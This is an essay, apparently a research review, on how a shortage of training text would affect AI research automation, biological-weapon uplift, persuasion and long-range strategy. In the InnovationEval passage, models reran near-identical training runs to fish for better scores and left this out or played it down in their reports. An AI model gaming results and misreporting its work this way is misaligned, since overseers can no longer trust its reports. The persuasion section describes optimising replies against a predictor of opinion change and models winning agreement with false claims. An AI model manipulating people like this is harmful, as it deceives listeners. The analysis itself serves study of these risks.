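| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Checkability would predict a different order. Serving code can be checked very well, since a program can time it and compare its output with the old version's, yet agents did worst on it. Staff may have assigned harder problems in that category, and fitting new code into a company's existing systems may be much harder than writing it for a contest. The 29% for environments matters under a data wall because it means that models could not yet reliably build the new environments that RLVR requires.

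Naam analysed the data from OpenAI's September report in an essay on the blog Noahpinion. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. An agent would have about a 5% chance of finishing a project of 20 such tasks if any failure ruined it, though agents can repair some of the failures they notice.

Anthropic publishes a similar measure of how much of its research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none fully autonomously.

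People also supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Post-training and safety researchers said the same of GPT-6.2 Astra, but some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections, but they matter here because, under a data wall, pretraining researchers would have to find ways of using less text.

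### Tests of open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of research that have no checker by using human experts as judges. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, further credit for chips, and internet access. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The researchers call this method a shadow evaluation.

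The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions much like those the human authors took, but they abandoned these directions after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished early, with more than half of their model budget unspent.

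The agents asked AI reviewers for comments on their papers over dozens of rounds, and no review recommended acceptance. Many reviews raised the same problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper may judge it more harshly or prefer their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the model and software probably don't explain the result. Two of the researchers acknowledge, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for their views on self-improving AI and that this could have influenced the work, though the team included people who disagreed with them.

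A program can judge open-ended research if the goal is to match a known discovery. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes its tasks from five published papers. It gives agents the data and older methods from each paper but withholds the new method. An agent using GPT-5 beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs, though in a single run it outperformed the human solution on one task.

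In a test called InnovationEval, Epoch AI gave newer models much more compute. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better post-training technique, with no internet access. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the models' methods with a human-developed one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable achieved no real gain. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods.

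Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them. A person would therefore have to check all such work, which removes part of the benefit of automating it.

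GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 fell short of the human result on InnovationEval, even though the paper reporting it was probably in their pretraining data. Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad experiments. This suggests that models struggle to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them. The test used only one human discovery, so an easier or harder one could have given a different score.

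### A test on which models beat the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reached a much more favourable result by removing the engineering from the tested model's task. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tests the last two. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next.

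The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and training a language model, and each attempt can use one chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on every task, and compared models with the best human attempt. If that expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

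Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

The same attempts show no acceleration in the quality of the models' final results. That quality, compared with the expert's and regardless of the computing power used, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The newest models did reach a good result much sooner than their predecessors, and METR's agents also did best at low budgets.

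*TasteVal* tests judgement under favourable conditions. The problem is fixed, a program returns a score after each experiment, and a better score always means progress. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as an answer, and they stopped too soon. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in those evaluations and in the main part of InnovationEval, so some of the difference may be real progress over a few months. Running Opus 5.5 through another shadow evaluation would help separate the effect of the newer model from that of the easier conditions.

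Current evidence suggests that models can match or beat experts at choosing the next experiment when the goal is fixed and feedback is quick and cheap. They seem much worse at deciding whether a goal is worth pursuing and whether a result is good enough.

### Where research judgement comes from

If judgement came mainly from pretraining, a data wall would hold back the parts of research that lack a checker. Greenblatt took a similar view in his Redwood Research essay, suggesting that models acquire judgement mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that it transfers poorly between fields. He guessed that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, judgement would improve at that slower pace wherever developers do not train it directly.

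He based this partly on trying to automate small research projects in AI safety. His agents could do straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. On a separate task, improving an already well-optimised system, they made perhaps a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. These are one researcher's impressions of models from early 2026, and he offers the link to pretraining as one possible explanation.

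The multiplier in *TasteVal* doubles every three months, which seems to conflict with the slow improvement Greenblatt describes. But all eight tasks have a numerical score, and developers can train on tasks of this type. If they did, the trend fits his view that reinforcement learning improves judgement in the field where it takes place. This kind of judgement could then keep improving after developers run out of new training text.

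Training it directly would take a lot of compute, though. A group of 16 attempts at a *TasteVal* task can use 640 chip-hours. With as many groups as DeepSeek's R1 run used, the experiments alone would take about 213 million chip-hours, roughly 2,000 times the total for that run. A developer could use smaller experiments or far fewer groups. Greenblatt agrees that companies generally cannot train models on experiments as large as the ones they will later run, but thinks skill from smaller ones might carry over without much difficulty.

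Training a model to choose research questions is harder, because the developer can't score its choices automatically. People could rate the model's proposals, but the model would learn what sounds promising to the raters, who are often wrong about which ideas will work. Greenblatt's explanation implies that a data wall would slow progress considerably on this part of research. No published experiment has tested the explanation by comparing the judgement of models that had different amounts of pretraining but the same later training.

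### Research that reduces the need for text

Automated research could weaken the data wall before models' judgement stops improving. If models found training methods that needed less text, developers could train better base models on the text they already have. Those models would be better at research and might find methods that need even less text.

Models would not have to automate all of AI research to make up for a dataset that had stopped growing. At the recent growth rate of training compute, methods that cut the text needed for a given result by a factor of 2.2 a year would be enough.

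Progress towards this goal is easy to check, since a developer can train small models on the same limited dataset in different ways and compare the results. The contest Prime Intellect used is similar. If every training step uses the same number of tokens, Fable's reduction from 3,290 steps to 2,726 also cut the training text by 17%. Between four and five cuts of that size each year would compound to the factor of 2.2.

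These savings would have to add up, however, and work on models thousands of times larger. Methods do sometimes carry over, as with Muon, a now widely used training algorithm that METR says was invented for the NanoGPT contest. But the agents in Prime Intellect's experiment were mostly catching up with people, and a saving people had already found would not help a developer already using it. Confirming a new saving at full scale would still take an expensive training run, and developers can afford only a few of those each year.

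Better methods may let a model learn grammar or algebra from far fewer examples, but the model still cannot learn a fact that appears nowhere in its training text. Such methods would therefore improve general reasoning more than knowledge of poorly documented subjects.

The computing power for experiments could become the main constraint too. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a fraction $s$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

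$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

If agents did 40% of the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole would be only 1.66 times faster. If they did 90% of it that fast, research would be 9.2 times faster. AI as Normal Technology uses this reasoning to argue that automating the checkable parts would not cause explosive progress. However, it does predict fast progress on narrow, measurable goals such as efficiency. Learning more from each page of training text is one such goal, so automated research could delay the data wall even on this sceptical view.

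### How strong the loop is

Whether the savings would speed up from one generation of models to the next depends on the strength of the feedback loop. In a simple version, each 1% improvement in the models leads to a further improvement of $r$ percent. If $r$ is 1 or more, progress sustains itself. If $r$ is lower, the total improvement levels off at $1/(1-r)$ times the initial gain.

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple version, this puts $r$ between 0.1 and 0.2, so an initial gain of 10% would grow to between 11% and 12.5%. He still expects very fast progress compared with other technologies, because people and growing computing power continue to drive it. He also says the available data are poor and he could be wrong, as earlier forecasters were when they underestimated AI.

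Jaffe and Sherburn show how much such estimates depend on their input data. They entered their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the automation of AI research. This raised the estimated chance that better research taste alone would set off a runaway loop from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that eight small tasks represent research at the leading companies and that a trend less than a year old will continue. Using the 14.6-month doubling time for final results would presumably have produced a much slower forecast.

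Part of Naam's case rests on OpenAI's figures for January to July. Over that period, agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and July's results were close to the average. In the company's later figures, success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, but agents working without help still failed more than half the time. Agents that succeed half the time can be very useful in a loop where people catch the mistakes, but a loop that runs without people needs high reliability.

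Greenblatt expects a larger effect mainly because he thinks a lot of progress in AI comes from fairly ordinary work. He argues that engineers with average judgement would speed up research considerably if they worked fast enough, and that models might soon resemble such engineers, with people supplying the ideas. In April 2026 he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

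OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the same year in which Villalobos and colleagues expect a single training run to use all the available text. If methods for training on less text arrive before then, base models could keep improving and there might be no noticeable wall. If they arrive later, researchers would have to look for them with models that could still write the code and run the experiments, but whose judgement had stopped improving.

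## Dangerous abilities that lack a fast checker

Making biological weapons, changing people's minds and winning political power all lack a fast checker, as choosing research questions does, and they are more directly dangerous. The effect of a data wall on these abilities depends on how else models can acquire them.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Laboratory work gives slow and expensive feedback. Cells take days to grow, and a mistake in the first hour may show only at the end. Each attempt uses up materials and staff time. A developer also can't save an experiment halfway through and restart it a thousand times with a different next step, as it could with a practice network of virtual machines.

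The largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with such work took place in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

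In a trial by Hong and colleagues, four people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of people with models and 18.8% of the others would succeed. The comparison shows little because, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

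The partial results slightly favour the group with access to models. That group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped a little, and a very large effect is unlikely.

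The help may have been limited because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

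The trial also shows that a laboratory would provide a poor training signal. If a developer used the main outcome as a pass-or-fail score, the trial's 153 results, with a success rate of 5.9%, would carry about 49 bits of information in total and take roughly 23,000 hours of work to produce. Only six such rounds would fit in a year.

Later models are much stronger, and Anthropic has judged them against two thresholds. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly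 help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about the thresholds, "with some uncertainty", for its strongest model, Mythos 5.1. It has also treated less capable models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

These are partly cautious judgements, and the evidence behind them is thin even for the lower threshold. According to the news summary *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depends on evaluations that take a lot of human labour. Without a fast checker, a developer has trouble both training this ability and measuring it.

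Knowledge from text seems to provide much of what CB-1 requires. A model that has read manuals, papers and discussions of failed experiments can explain a procedure or suggest why it went wrong. The user still has to carry out the procedure, which is where most participants in the trial failed. Text provides less of what CB-2 requires, because it cannot contain the results of experiments that nobody has done. Programs can check some of the computer-based design work, so RLVR could improve models at that part, but only laboratory experiments can show whether a design works.

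### Persuasion

AI systems already persuade people better than human experts do, at least in short text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a project of AISI and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers instructed general-purpose models to persuade by providing information, and offered many of the human persuaders cash prizes of up to £1,000.

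| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Paid online workers, chosen at random | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics and had eight hours of paid preparation. They spent another eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. After the coaching, they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

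In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

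Surveying people is a slow way to check whether their opinions have changed, which no program can observe. A second model can learn to predict people's reactions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change it most.

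This raised the effect of two open models by an average of 2.32 points. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating a much larger 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading closed models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Imitating 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain.

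At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations would take about 8,400 hours of people's time. That is a lot for a research group but little for a company whose chatbot millions of people use every week, although the company would still have to measure opinions before and after. The method only selected replies, without changing the persuading model's parameters. Reinforcement learning against the same predictions could make the model more persuasive than selection did, but it would also give the model more opportunity to exploit errors in the predictions.

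A checker that misses false claims would make the model more dangerous. Listeners in the 2026 experiments could hardly detect such claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model that learns to win agreement with false claims has exploited its checker's failure to detect them, and exploiting that failure is much of what makes manipulation harmful.

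A survey taken right after the conversation is also a poor measure of lasting influence. When the 2026 team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. To train for lasting changes of opinion, a developer would have to wait months for each score.

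### Long-range strategy

Patel thinks that RLVR cannot directly teach skills such as winning an election or building a company, because nobody can replay these events to find out which decision mattered. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that a model would instead have to learn from a few ambiguous experiences. He thinks that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently from each example as people do.

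Optimists reply that a model need not learn strategy during training if it can learn on the job. A new employee may take six months to become useful, and a model that could keep six months of work in its context, the text it can take into account at once, might learn just as much without changing its parameters. Patel doubts that practice on short tasks prepares a model for this. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

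Tom Reed goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), an essay he warns contains "bombastic claims". He argues that the written record contains the wrong kind of text for most tasks. Programmers leave behind code, so a model that learns to predict code learns to program, but politicians and founders mostly leave descriptions and advice. Reed compares training a model on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He notes that Claude writes compelling strategy advice for the board game Dominion but doesn't play it especially well.

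Reed thinks more efficient learning would not help where the relevant data do not exist. Simulation would not help either, in his view, because a market's response to a product depends on preferences that nobody knows until people act on them. He concludes that models can learn such skills only by being widely used in the real economy.

Neither writer offers a measurement of strategic ability, and Reed relies partly on not having seen evidence against his view. Their reasons also apply more to exceptional skill than to useful help. A politician or general who already has power could benefit from a model that drafts plans, persuades supporters and breaks into rivals' computers, while making the strategic choices personally. Their argument is strongest for an AI system that would have to outmanoeuvre experienced people on its own.

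### Whether practice on checkable tasks carries over

RLVR could still improve these abilities indirectly. A model that learns to plan and correct mistakes in mathematics might do both better elsewhere. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model. They trained one copy with GRPO on mathematics problems and another on a stronger model's worked solutions, and tested both on other subjects:

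| Test | Base model | RLVR on mathematics | Imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

RLVR on mathematics improved all of these scores, while imitation lowered several. But some of the gains look suspiciously large. A base model that scores 10.7% on planning may fail mainly because it doesn't answer in the required format, which practice on any set of questions could teach it. Both kinds of training raised the planning score by more than 50 points, which fits this explanation.

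*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports a follow-up that trained two models, the Qwen base model and an instruction-tuned Gemma model, on mathematics problems from the same project. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its scores on every task.

The researchers attribute this to RLVR changing which strategies a model prefers. If training rewards exhaustive search, for example, the model will search more often on other problems too, including those where search hurts performance as well as those where it helps. The average number of different strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. RLVR can still help a model solve new kinds of problems. On BoxNet, a task unlike its training problems, the share that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024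 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after training on mathematics alone.

Longer training may make transfer worse. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tested a model every 100 steps during mathematics training. After the first 100 steps, the model had gained 1.74 points on mathematics and lost 0.31 on other subjects, and the gap widened as training continued. The loss is small, but the trend runs against a developer's hope that more mathematics training would eventually produce a better strategist.

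Transfer also depends on the model's pretraining data. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained Qwen models on six kinds of task. Training in other domains readily improved performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text. Under a data wall, transfer should therefore work best for subjects that the pretraining data already covers well. Biology and politics both have a large literature, although Reed would object that the writing on politics describes political skill without recording its practice.

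The limits are clearer in open-ended conversation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 5,000 mathematics problems with a checker or 5,000 chat prompts with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, training with the checker raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9, and training with the reward model raised it to 61.2. Another model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3. On the mathematics test MATH500, the chat-trained model scored 79.2%, almost as high as the 79.8% of the model trained on mathematics. Another language model graded the open-ended answers, so the 61.2 may partly reflect biases that the grader and the reward model share.

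*R2-Write* (2026) found a similar difference in creative writing. It compared models that reason at length before answering with versions that do not, and reasoning improved writing much less than it improved mathematics.

Commercial behaviour also points to limited transfer. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens" but that it has fundamental limits. He also said that models from different companies were diverging as each company chose which skills to train. Reed cites a supplier whose engineers spend about a week building each environment to correct one observed failure. He argues that companies would not need so many environments if skills transferred freely. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a company would pay for direct practice even if transfer already provided half of the benefit.

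None of these experiments tested laboratory work, persuasion or political strategy, and all of them trained models with at most 32 billion parameters. The results are evidence of some transfer to nearby skills, such as science questions and short planning problems, but there is little here to show whether a model trained on a million software tasks could run an election campaign.

### Replacing the checker with a judge

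A developer can also give up on exact checking and have a language model score the attempts. A single overall score is vague, so many projects give the judge a written list of criteria, called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats RLVR as the special case with only one criterion. In general, the reward for an answer $y$ to a task $x$ can be written as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

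where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose that a rubric for a business plan gives 3 points for a realistic estimate of costs, 2 for naming the main competitors and 3 for saying what would show that the plan is failing. A plan that meets the first two criteria scores 5/8, or 0.625. Attempts can then differ even when none is perfect, which gives GRPO something to work with.

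The method works to some extent. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used checkers for questions with known answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone. In mathematics, rubrics can penalise faulty reasoning that a checker of final answers would accept. Yin and colleagues' chat-trained model is further evidence that a learned judge can improve open-ended answers. Reward models with only 3 or 4 billion parameters produced most of the same gain.

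The main difficulty with learned judges is reliability, not speed. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a judge with 72 billion parameters took about 80 seconds per training step to score one answer to each of 128 questions. But it offered no formal guarantee, and it was more open to inconsistency and reward hacking than a proof checker. DeepSeek had limited its use of learned judges for much the same reason.

A more basic problem is that the judge may not have the right answer. The business plan could meet every criterion and still lead to bankruptcy, because the rubric contains someone's beliefs about good plans instead of the results of trying them. The model would learn to produce what the judge rates highly, as it would if people were rating research proposals. Better judges would help, but their knowledge also comes from text, and some projects take their criteria directly from web pages. A rubric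 can help a model practice skills that people understand and have written about, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has.

Rubrics may still make more tasks trainable as models improve. In August 2026 a researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code that reproduced an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels to a judge. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and scored three attempts by each model.

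The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt failed until GPT-5 when graded only as right or wrong, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The early attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have detected little difference between them, and in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for RLVR. Later models produced nearly complete versions with specific faults, such as a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate. At that point, the same list of requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones.

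Some tasks that seem uncheckable today may therefore only be too hard for current models to make attempts worth scoring. But this was a single programming task with a published answer, and the researcher could write the list of 14 requirements because others had already done the experiment. Nobody can write a similar list that guarantees winning an election. The finding is more relevant to scientific work, where an expert can often recognise partial progress, than to contests between people.

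### The effect of a data wall on each ability

The fourth premise of the data wall argument, that the checkable abilities matter most for severe risk, is too strong. Models have reached a level of biological and chemical knowledge that Anthropic considers dangerous, and they are more persuasive than experts in text. Neither ability has a fast checker, so some severe risks can evidently grow through pretraining, human feedback or transfer.

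A data wall would come too late to prevent models from helping with known biological and chemical weapons. This conclusion is fairly secure, since the relevant text is already in the training data and Anthropic judges that its models have passed the lower threshold. Progress towards designing new weapons would probably slow, because it depends on broad knowledge and judgement that no laboratory can train quickly. Confidence in that should be only moderate, because RLVR on other subjects seems to improve scientific reasoning, and developers could keep adding each year's new biology papers, which make up a tiny part of all text. The hands-on skill of the person in the laboratory would hardly depend on the supply of text.

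A data wall would probably slow progress in AI persuasion only a little. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much pretraining compute added about 1.6 points of persuasive effect. Pretraining compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so a complete halt in that growth would reduce yearly gains by about 1.1 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Developers can keep improving that later training with human reactions, which do not run out as web pages do. We can be fairly confident in this forecast for short text conversations, but much less so for lasting influence, which hardly anyone has measured.

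How much a data wall would slow progress in long-range strategy depends on what is holding models back. If Greenblatt is right that judgement comes mostly from pretraining, a data wall would slow strategy more than almost any other ability. If Reed is right that the text never contained the needed experience, another ten trillion tokens would have added little, and progress would depend on how widely people let models act in the real world. The transfer experiments are too small and too far from politics or business to show which view is right, so any forecast for this ability deserves very little confidence.
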